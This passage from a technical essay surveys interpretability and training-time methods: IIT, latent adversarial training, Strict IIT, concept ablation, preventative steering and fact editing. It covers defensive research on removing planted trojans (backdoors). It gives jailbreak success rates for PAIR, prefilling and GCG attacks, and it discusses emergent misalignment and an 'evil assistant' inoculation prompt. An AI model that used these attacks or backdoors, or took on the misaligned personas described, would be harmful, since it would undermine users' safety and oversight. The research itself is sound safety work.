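- It should still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.

The difficulty is with the second condition. A model that is safe on all pseudo-inputs is also safe on the real inputs they cover, but a model that is safe on every real input can still fail on a pseudo-input that no real input matches. Training then penalizes behavior that would never have occurred, and the model may lose useful abilities as a result. If the adversary could choose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", no model could pass. Christiano therefore restricts which descriptions count. Hubinger proposes weighting each description by how likely it is to come up in use, so that impossible situations count for little, but this requires a person or a model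 to estimate those probabilities well.

The same problem occurs in the network for "and". If zeros and ones are the only inputs, answering "false" in the state (0.45, 0.50) was harmless. The training step changed that answer anyway and made the network less confident on three real inputs.

### Attacking the internal state

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) turned the idea into a procedure for neural networks. An adversary, the "Surgeon", changes the network's activations to make it perform badly, and training then makes the network robust to the change. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon only has to find the internal switch that the factors would flip, so it doesn't need the factors themselves.

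A Surgeon with no limits always wins, because it can write any output into the last layer. Jermyn suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and bounding the size of each change. A commenter on the post points out that small changes will not flip the switch if it is a single activation that becomes very large when the factors appear. Another asks whether training might make the network's internals harder to attack, as if encrypted, and leave the bad behavior in place. As in the two-route worry, the network would then satisfy the training objective without acquiring the behavior the training was meant to produce.

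Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method. With f for the layers below the attack, g for those above and δ for the change, training solves

min over weights of Σ over i of ( max over δᵢ of Loss( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ),  with δᵢ no larger than ε

where yᵢ is the ordinary correct answer. They note that not every internal state has an input that produces it, and regard this as the source of the method's potential, since training can then cover failures for which nobody has an example. They still limit how far the states can stray. Each perturbed activation has to stay between the lowest and highest values that natural activations take in the same batch. This keeps single neurons in range, but it does nothing about combinations like (0.45, 0.50).

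The tests used trojans, hidden behaviors that researchers plant in a network to be set off by a particular trigger. In the image experiment, the researchers planted eight trojans in a classifier, then trained it further on clean images while perturbing either the pixels or the activations in a late layer. They compared the two methods by the best tradeoffs each achieved between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Perturbing the activations improved these tradeoffs 68% more than perturbing the pixels did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image, the advantage was 1.5%. Random perturbations of the same size did worse than adversarial ones, so moving the activations away from their natural values was not enough by itself.

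The results on text were weaker. In a classifier, the advantage was about 1% on both measures. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the method was better at removing trojans with one dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, further training without the triggers made the trojans more entrenched, whether the perturbations were random, adversarial in the first layer or adversarial deeper in the network. The rival method in the text experiments also perturbed word vectors rather than words, so both methods trained on states that text almost certainly cannot produce. Only the image experiment compares training on such states with training on real inputs.

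### Jailbreaks

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) paired each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. An adversary changed the model's internal state at the positions of the request, usually in four layers at once, to make the harmful answer more likely. They then trained the model to refuse despite the change.

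The table compares the original Llama-3-8B-instruct with two versions that had refusal training, one on text alone and the other also under perturbations of its word vectors and internal states. All figures are percentages, and those for the two trained versions are averages over three runs.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With perturbed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of plain harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
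| Success of requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Success of optimized strings (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Success of many examples plus optimized strings | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

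All of these attacks are ordinary text, so the last column is direct evidence that training on states no text produces can improve behavior on real inputs. But the version with perturbed states used nine times as much computation as refusal training, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the extra computation. The model trained with perturbed states still complied with nearly all harmless requests but lost 2.6 points on MMLU. Sheshadri and colleagues also found prompts by hand that got past the defense.

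They report similar benefits for removing trojans without knowing the trigger and for making models forget unwanted knowledge. A later study, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), examines how this training changes the model's internal representation of refusal.

### What separates these results from IIT

Latent adversarial training teaches the network to resist a change to its internal state, because the target is still the answer it should have given without the change, whereas IIT teaches it to follow the copied value, because the target is the counterfactual label. A network could get better at resisting changes by ignoring odd internal states, but that would make it worse at following copied values. So although the jailbreak results show that training on unreachable states can carry over to real inputs, we can't predict from them what it will do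 in IIT.

No published experiment seems to isolate this effect in IIT itself. The main experiments of Geiger and colleagues do not separate swaps ending in reachable states from swaps ending in unreachable ones. Their comparison with data augmentation on MNIST-PVR comes closest, but the small difference there could also come from how often each digit appeared in each position.

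## Does a perfect training score prove the intended structure?

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero over every pair of inputs, the network and the causal model agree on every swap of an aligned variable. In practice, the loss rarely covers every pair. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* cites this guarantee and makes the stronger claim that training to reduce the loss can effectively impose the desired structure. Whether that is true depends on which swaps the loss covers, and it never covers swaps of unaligned components, the parts of the network to which the researcher assigned no variable.

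### Low losses and missing swaps

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, a small enough loss gives the same guarantee as a loss of zero. If the network gives the wrong answer after a swap, the label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that swap is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the losses on all swaps add up to less than that, no swap can fail. An average loss also limits the failures:

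share of failed swaps ≤ average loss / 0.693

An average of 0.01, for example, allows at most 1.4% of swaps to fail. But that limit applies only to the swaps included in the average. For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues trained on a million of the 250 billion ordered pairs that could be made from their 500,000 training examples.

A random sample can miss failures that are concentrated on a few inputs. Suppose the three-digit adder fails whenever the base is (9, 9, 9). That affects 1,000 of its million pairs for each variable, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

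The loss also swaps one variable at a time, and a network can pass all of these swaps but fail when two variables change together. Take an adder with h₁ = x + y and h₃ = z as the aligned neurons, and give it unaligned copies h₄ = x + y and h₅ = z. Let the output be

h₁ + h₃ + min(|h₁ − h₄|, |h₃ − h₅|)

On a real input, both differences are 0, so the sum is right. Copying only h₁ or only h₃ makes one difference nonzero, but the minimum is still 0. If both are copied from (4, 5, 6) and the base is (1, 2, 3), the output is 9 + 6 + 3 = 18, while the causal model gives 15. Training could also include joint swaps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes a form of DAS that copies several variables at once, each from its own source.

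### Unaligned parts that cancel

Even a loss of zero on every pair and every combination of aligned variables would leave the unaligned components untested. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them aligned. The problem occurs, for example, with these values:

h₁ = 3x + 2,  h₂ = x,  h₃ = x,  output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

The causal model has one variable, which holds 3x + 2, and the alignment assigns it to h₁.

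| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Source, x = 4 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Base, with h₁ copied | 14 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Base, with h₂ copied | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Base, with h₃ copied | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Base, with h₂ and h₃ copied | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

h₂ and h₃ both come from the base and cancel, so every swap of h₁ gives the counterfactual label and the IIT loss is exactly zero. But copying h₂ alone changes the answer from 5 to 8, and the causal model has no variable that could explain the change.

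Whether this is a defect depends on what is claimed about the network. Its output is correct for every x, and h₂ equals h₃ on every input. But the IIT loss does not require them to be equal outside the training inputs. If h₃ were min(x, 10) and training used only values up to 10, the loss would still be zero, but for x = 12 the network would output 38 + 12 − 10 = 40 instead of 38.

Geiger and colleagues call the relation they prove a constructive abstraction, a term from Beckers and Halpern. On a web page about their benchmark, Gupta and colleagues object that the original definition is stricter because it also covers interventions on unaligned components. These correspond to doing nothing in the causal model, so they must leave the output unchanged. Fixing h₂ at 4 violates this requirement. The proof is valid for the weaker relation, which covers only aligned swaps.

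Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the general problem identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can rule out the alternatives. They compare it to telling a magnetized iron filing from an unmagnetized one that looks and weighs the same, which requires a magnet. Swapping h₂ can distinguish the network above from one that just outputs h₁, but swapping h₁ cannot.

### Strict IIT

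Gupta and colleagues add that swap to the training. Their method, Strict IIT, picks an unaligned component U, copies its activations from a source, and trains the network to give the base's ordinary answer y_b anyway:

L_strict(U) = Σ over all b and s of Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← s) )

To see the effect in the example, let the output be h₁ + a(h₂ − h₃), where a is a weight that training can change. Copying h₂ from the source shifts the output by a(x_s − x_b), so with squared error the loss on this swap is

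a² (x_s − x_b)²

The loss is 9 when a = 1, x_b = 1 and x_s = 4. It is zero for all pairs only if a = 0, and the network then ignores both unaligned neurons.

No input can produce the state behind this loss, (5, 4, 1), because h₂ equals h₃ on every input. Strict IIT therefore adds another kind of training on unreachable states. Here, however, as in latent adversarial training, the network's output should stay the same despite the change to its internal state.

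Training on both kinds of swap involves some tradeoff. In a test on four tasks, giving the strict loss half the weight of the other losses worked best. A lower weight let more swaps of unaligned components change the answer, while a higher weight reduced IIA. Gupta and colleagues also considered blocking gradients outside the intended circuit and freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well.

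### The comparison on 16 tasks

INTERPBENCH, Gupta and colleagues' collection of small networks, allows a direct comparison of IIT and Strict IIT. Most of its causal models come from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, and perform tasks such as detecting spam keywords or removing repeated tokens. Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. They gave the new transformers up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads had no counterpart in the program. They call the components aligned with the program the circuit.

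Researchers trained two networks on each of 16 tasks, one with IIT and one with Strict IIT. All the networks reached 100% IIA on validation data. The researchers then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from other inputs, and counted how often the output was no longer the correct answer for the base input.

In the IIT networks, several unaligned components had large effects on the output despite perfect IIA. In the Strict IIT networks, no unaligned component changed more than 9% of the outputs, and in 12 of the 16 tasks the figure rounded to zero.

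This is good evidence that the problem with unaligned components occurs in trained networks and that Strict IIT reduces it. It is weaker evidence that the strict networks have exactly the intended structure, because the test uses the same kind of swap as the training.

### Replacing activations with means and zeros

Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two ablations, which remove a component's information instead of replacing it with information from another input. Mean ablation sets the component to its average over the dataset, and zero ablation sets it to zero. The table shows results for six of the 16 tasks. The first three columns show the largest percentage of outputs changed by intervening on any single unaligned component. The last column shows the accuracy that remains after mean ablation of all unaligned components at once.

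| Task | Swap | Mean | Zero | Accuracy, all set to means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 9 | 9 | 43 | 0.0 |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | 0 | 0 | 100 | 52.5 |
| Extracting unique tokens | 4 | 4 | 11 | 88.9 |
| Detecting spam keywords | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100.0 |
| Abbreviating tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74.1 |
| Classifying tokens by emoji | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 |

The strict networks passed almost as well under mean ablation of one component at a time as under swaps. Under zero ablation, unaligned components had some effect in half of the 16 tasks.

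One reading, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, is that the circuits are not entirely true. The other is that zero ablation is an unreliable test because it may set a component to a value it never takes, a view they describe as widely held. The results would be consistent with each other if the unaligned components contributed a constant. Suppose that a network for 3x + 2 outputs the sum of an aligned neuron h₁ = 3x − 5 and an unaligned neuron that is always 7. Swaps and mean ablation leave the 7 in place. Zero ablation removes it and makes every output too low by 7, even though the unaligned neuron computes nothing that depends on x.

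Strict IIT allows such constants because its loss penalizes only changes in the output. But they may not explain all the effects of zero ablation. Most of the unaligned components with large effects had small activations that varied little. The exceptions included a block in the last layer of one network, and Gupta and colleagues could not explain its role.

The results in the last column of the table are harder to attribute to the use of zeros, because there all unaligned components were set to their means at once. This left three of the 14 classification networks with less than 75% accuracy. Accuracy on the first task in the table fell to 0%, partly because an answer had to be within 0.05 to count. With a tolerance of 0.25 it reached 84.1%, but the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing many components together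 can easily push a network into unnatural states, and they expect the same of realistic models.

Another possible cause is backup behavior, in which unaligned components compensate for each other. Suppose three copies of x replace each of h₂ and h₃ in the earlier example, and the network uses the median of each group. No single swap can change a median, so the strict loss is zero, even though swapping two copies in one group changes the answer.

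For later additions to the benchmark, Gupta and colleagues changed the strict loss to discourage this. In the same run, they swap each unaligned component with probability 1/2. In the median example, each median then changes with probability 1/2. The answer changes if exactly one of them does, which also has probability 1/2.

Testing every combination is possible only in small networks, since 20 unaligned components have more than a million combinations. On their web page, Gupta and colleagues write that the number of interventions grows exponentially if they are done naively, and that their approach does not scale.

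### Reusing the procedure

Even on small programs, the training often fails in a more ordinary way, producing a network that doesn't behave like its program on new inputs. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues report using Strict IIT to make more test networks from 30 candidate programs. They reloaded each trained transformer and tested it on new inputs. Of the 30 candidates, 21 failed this check, one did not compile in time, and eight remained.

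The networks in these failures gave wrong answers, so the failures are not evidence that a network can reach right answers by the wrong mechanism. Some of the programs may also have been unusually hard, because INTERPBENCH already included 59 from the same collection. But researchers cannot assume that this training will produce a network that does the task.

Tan and colleagues also found that 48 of the benchmark's 86 networks had the same circuits as eight others at the level of detail used for evaluation, so they excluded the 48 as duplicates. Success on many INTERPBENCH networks may therefore mean success on only a few different structures.

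### Searching for the alignment

In IIT, the researcher chooses the alignment before training. If a network was trained another way, the researcher has to search for an alignment, and the search can reach a perfect IIA for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Intervening on a subspace can change the output as if a variable had changed, even though the effect comes from a dormant pathway and part of the subspace is disconnected from the output.

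A network with three hidden neurons is enough to produce the effect:

h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output comes from h₃. The neuron h₁ also holds x but is not connected to the output, and h₂ is connected to it but is 0 on every input.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Base, with h₃ copied | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
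| Base, with direction (1, 1, 0) copied | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

Copying the direction (1, 1, 0) raises the average of h₁ and h₂ from 0.5 to 2, its value on the source, so both neurons rise by 1.5. The rise in h₂ adds 3 to the output, which equals the difference between the two inputs. The swap succeeds for every pair, although h₃, the neuron that normally carries x to the output, never changes.

For a direction v of length 1, a swap always gives the right output if

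(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1

Both (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 satisfy this equation, as do infinitely many other directions. A search that rewards only the right output scores the first no higher than the others.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions, but credit the examples with moving the field forward.

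Good directions are hard to tell from bad ones. One possible check is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears, which reveals the illusion.

But the same check can reject a good explanation. Suppose a network adds p and q, its hidden neurons are p + q and p − q, and its output is the first neuron. Copying the direction (1, 1) replaces p and leaves q alone. With p = 1 and q = 2 in the base, and p = 4 and q = 6 in the source, the new state is (6, 2), which is the natural state for p = 4 and q = 2, and the output is correctly 6. The second neuron isn't connected to the output, but the direction must include it to replace p without also replacing q. Removing it leaves a swap of the first neuron alone, which copies both p and q from the source and gives 10.

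Makelov and colleagues conclude that a successful intervention on a subspace needs additional evidence, such as evidence that the pathway is active on ordinary inputs, but they do not reject such interventions altogether. Liu and Chen later tested planted pathways, and their results suggest that the concern is justified for DAS, at least when a convenient pathway exists.

### Alignments that can fit almost anything

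Searching over more flexible alignments creates a broader problem, because the alignment itself can do part of the computation. The three-digit adder that outputs h₂ = x + y + z is an example. It failed almost every swap when S₁, the partial sum x + y, was aligned with h₁. Now describe its state by three new coordinates:

u = h₂ − h₃,  w = h₃,  r = h₁ − h₂ + h₃

On every input, u is x + y and w is z. If S₁ is aligned with u, a researcher swaps S₁ by copying u from the source and converting the result back into neurons, which gives h₂ = u + w. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), u is 9 from the source and w is 3 from the base, so the output is 12, which matches the counterfactual label. Every other swap of S₁ also produces the correct label.

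The network has not changed, and its output still comes straight from one neuron. The conversion back to neurons, which the researcher supplied, adds the third digit to the partial sum. DAS could not find this alignment because it only rotates the coordinates, and no rotation of these three neurons passes every swap.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that sufficiently flexible alignments can match any algorithm to any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

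- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different internal states in every layer.
- In every layer, some internal state produces each possible output.
- The network has room to represent the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because every state identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore look up the input, assign the algorithm's value at that point, and convert each swapped combination into a state that gives the desired output. The comparison includes only values that inputs or earlier swaps can produce.

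The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned one would work on new inputs. The researchers describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore also trained non-linear maps and measured IIA on examples held out from that training.

On the task of comparing equalities between pairs of objects, a non-linear map reached an IIA above 80% in a randomly initialized network. A second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The tested algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, although these models could not do the task.

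The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA before and throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their score rose with the model's accuracy. However, one algorithm for the equality task stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers attribute this to the maps still not being powerful enough.

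These results matter for judging networks trained without IIT. Suppose a search over alignments finds the relation between verb phrases in the BERT model trained with data augmentation. If the same search also succeeds in an untrained copy of BERT, the high IIA is little evidence of what the trained network learned. The results do not directly weaken the zero-loss guarantee for IIT, because IIT keeps the alignment fixed and trains the weights to fit it.

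## Do other edits to a network's internals hold beyond their training data?

IIT is one of several methods in which researchers look inside a network, choose a part of it, and either change that part or train the rest of the network around it. Researchers have tested some of the other methods on much larger language models, using questions quite unlike the data used for the edit. The results are mixed, and a failure on new inputs can have two causes.

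One cause is that the edit puts the network into an unnatural state, where later layers may respond through a hidden pathway. The other is that the researchers fitted the edit on too few kinds of natural state. The three-digit adder shows that narrow fitting can cause the failure by itself. Suppose a researcher wants an edit that sets the third digit to 0, but looks for it only on inputs whose third digit repeats the first. On (1, 2, 1), setting either the first or the third digit to 0 lowers the sum from 4 to 3, so the researcher may choose the edit that changes the first. On (1, 2, 5), that edit gives 7 instead of 3. The edited state is still natural, because (0, 2, 5) is a permitted input and the network adds it correctly.

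### Removing a concept during training

Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on new examples, can change behavior that the examples don't cover. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this without changing the training data.

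The method starts by finding directions in the model's activations that stand for unwanted concepts. The candidates are either the main directions in which ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A person reads the texts on which each candidate is most active and picks out the unwanted directions, which in this case responded to illegal activities, violence or secrets. The search uses only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, and none of the test questions.

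The model then goes through fine-tuning with those directions removed. For perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, the state becomes

h_new = h − Σ over i of (uᵢ · h) uᵢ

For example, removing u = (0.6, 0.8) from h = (3, 1) gives (1.44, −1.08). The removal applies to the gradients as well as the activations, so plain gradient descent doesn't change how the weights that read this layer respond to u, or what the weights that write to it add along u. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction and run the model normally. Like IIT, the method trains a network partly on states it won't be in when people use it.

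In two models fine-tuned on insecure code, concept ablation reduced misaligned answers to general questions by a factor of 18 (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct) and 6 (Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct). Both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not explain the result, since models trained that way were much more misaligned than ablated models that wrote vulnerable code equally often. Removing random directions, or the most prominent ones, also reduced misalignment less than removing the directions the researchers had picked.

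kh4dien and colleagues also tested the method on multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue that pointed to the right answer in every training example and to the wrong one in the test. In some cases, concept ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It failed when the model had to separate a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate features for these two related grammatical concepts. This looks like a problem with finding the right direction, not with unnatural states.

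The researchers acknowledge a more basic limit. The method stops a model from using certain directions but doesn't determine what the model uses instead. If other directions also carry the concept, or if earlier layers learn to send it by another route, the unwanted behavior can return. IIT is more specific because the causal model gives an intended answer after every swap, but someone has to know the intended computation.

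### How much else disappears?

These edits can look more selective on a single benchmark than they are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. An 18-fold reduction on one dataset is therefore weaker evidence about other datasets than it may seem.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the directions to remove. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the activations gave a small subspace that was similar across four domains. Removing it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% across 83 questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions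 left the rate at 27.5%.

But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for that narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf notes that the drop isn't independent evidence, because he measured the narrow behavior with the same alignment scores, and an edit that improves every answer would automatically lower this score. He also suggests that giving reckless advice in one area may already be part of the disposition that the subspace carries. The result differs from concept ablation on code, where the narrow skill remained.

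The effect also depended on when the subspace was removed. Removing it only while a fine-tuned model was generating answers eliminated 36.0% of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited the weights after fine-tuning to clear the subspace, but the behavior returned at the same dose of injected activation as before, and about 97% of the direction that carried it again lay inside the subspace. These experiments cover only one model. The random control had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but not necessarily the same share of the model's activity.

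*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a softer constraint, a penalty during fine-tuning when chosen features move in the direction associated with misalignment. The penalty worked much less well when the researchers kept the same features but shuffled the directions, so limiting movement in general was not enough. Constraining more features usually reduced both misalignment and performance on the training task.

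### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks like the opposite of concept ablation. It adds the direction of an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning and stops afterwards. The direction, called a persona vector, is the difference between the model's average activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't.

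A simplified calculation shows why it can work. Suppose the trait has a strength of 1 in the original model and the training examples call for 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the strength to 5.

| Added during training | Total before learning | Change that training makes | Strength after the vector is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | −2 | −1 |
| −4 | −3 | +8 | 9 |

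With 4 added, the model already fits the examples, so it doesn't need to learn the trait. With 6 added, training changes the model to counteract the vector. Subtracting the vector during training has the opposite effect to adding it. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied the method in *Shifting the Gradient*. (Satchel Grant also led the earlier paper on divergent states.) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly malicious responses, then asked it 20 new questions designed to bring out the trait. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average "evil" score was 91.7 without protection and 33.3 with the vector. With a random vector of the same length, the score was still 98% of the unprotected score. With a vector for sycophancy,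 the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, it was 95%.

The measured gradients fit the calculation. Training pushed activations toward the evil direction without the vector and away from that direction with it. But this was only part of the explanation, because when Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil direction without changing the activations, the model still reached a score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 in ordinary training of the same length. The model presumably learned the trait through other directions.

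The vector was meant to block only the evil trait, but it also weakened a harmless habit. In a version of the data with every response in capital letters, the unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its test answers in capitals, while the model trained with the vector did so for only 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented the evil trait almost completely but also blocked the habit of writing in capitals.

Results varied by trait and model. The hallucination vector only lowered the score for making things up from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3-4B. Even without steering, training moved Qwen3-4B's activations away from the vector, so the vector was probably a poor match for what the model learned.

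### New facts and side effects

Chen and Arditi (2025) tested whether preventative steering interferes with useful learning in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 questions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on another rephrasing from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model hallucinate more. With preventative steering, hallucination returned to its original level and accuracy was 79%. When the fine-tuned model was instead steered at run time to reduce hallucination by the same amount, accuracy was 37%.

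They also reported that preventative steering preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that MMLU scores changed little in three models, but they found large changes in how often the models refused harmful requests. The table shows the results, in percentages, when they fine-tuned on data that encourages hallucination and added the hallucination vector at the greatest strength they tested.

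| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no vector | Harmful requests that succeeded, with vector | Hallucination, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The vector changed refusals far more than hallucination, its intended target. This happened to improve safety, perhaps because the vector counteracted damage that the fine-tuning data had done to the models' refusals. With sycophancy vectors, results varied across safety tests. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while another test showed no overall change and a third showed a small improvement. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones show that an edit can change other behavior even when the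 MMLU score stays stable.

The prompt used at test time also affects the results. Grant and colleagues found that most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction to the model, differed from the one in training. Inoculation prompting, a related defense, adds a sentence such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples instead of adding a vector to the activations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code could still give misaligned answers under entirely benign system prompts. Testing a protected model under only one prompt can therefore make the protection look weaker or stronger than it is.

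### Why steering vectors vary between inputs

Researchers more often apply steering vectors to a finished model at run time. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the vectors' effects varied across inputs and that reasonable changes to the prompt could disrupt them. More recent studies found similar results.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors with seven types of prompt. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite. Vectors for the same behavior could also point in different directions when the prompt types differed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which used 250 samples to make each vector and 500 to test it, also reports large variation within and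 between datasets. No prompt type was clearly better than the others in either study.

A steering vector's average effect can hide the samples on which it has the wrong effect. Researchers usually make the vector by averaging the differences between activations with and without the desired behavior. Suppose three samples have the differences (3, 0), (3, 1) and (−3, 2), so the vector is v = (1, 1). If a sample's response is the dot product of v with its own difference, the three responses are 3, 4 and −1. The average response is 2, although the vector has the wrong effect on the third sample. Under this assumption, the average response is always positive unless v is zero, because it equals the dot product of v with itself.

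In this simplified model, the average response on the fitting data always equals the squared length of v:

(1/n) × Σ over i of dᵢ · v = v · v

where dᵢ is the difference for sample i. It can't be negative, no matter how many samples respond in the wrong way. A positive average on similar data is therefore weak evidence that the vector will work on a particular new input.

The model also fits Braun and colleagues' findings on which steering vectors work. Steering was more effective when the activation differences used to fit the vector pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behavior were easier to separate. They conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the target behavior. Steering can fail for this reason even if the added vector keeps the network among natural states.

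### Changing one stored fact

A fact edit changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question, for example that Anna lives in Turin instead of Oslo. The edited model can answer that question perfectly and still fail on questions that follow from the new fact, such as which country Anna lives in.

Suppose a layer with weights W turns a vector for a question into a vector for the answer. The smallest change to W that makes question k give the new answer v_new is

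W_new = W + (v_new − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

For any other question q, the answer then changes by

(v_new − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

The last factor is the share of the edit that q receives. In the table, we assume an answer switches once it receives more than half of the change.

| Question | Vector | Share of the change | Should the answer change? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Anna live? | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | yes |
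| Which city is Anna's home? | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Where does Anna's sister live? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | no | yes |
| Which country does Anna live in? | (0, 1) | 0 | yes | no |

The edit spreads between questions according to how similar their vectors are, regardless of what the new fact implies. Even if part of the change reached the last question, it would be a change from Oslo to Turin, not from Norway to Italy.

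Whether changing Anna's city to Turin also updates her country depends on how the network finds the country. A network that looks up her city and then that city's country needs only one edit. A network that stores her country separately will still answer "Norway". Both networks gave the right answers before the edit, and both pass a test that covers only her city. The edit fails in the second network because it was fitted only to the question about her city. This can happen even when the new value is natural, since the network also produces "Turin" for people who do live there.

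Rephrased questions don't solve this problem. Chen and Arditi tested 1,000 new facts with rephrasings, which measured whether the model had learned the facts but not whether it could use them. With IIT, a researcher could write a causal model in which the country depends on the city, then train on swaps of the city. The training target would then include the change of country, but not any consequence missing from the causal model.

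### Copying an answer's position between label formats

The experiment with multiple-choice labels in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* is a clearer example of an edit that transfers in one direction but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers copied a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call the carrier. They fitted it at the last token in layer 17, on questions whose options were labeled with uppercase letters. Then they changed the labels of the source and base questions without retraining anything.

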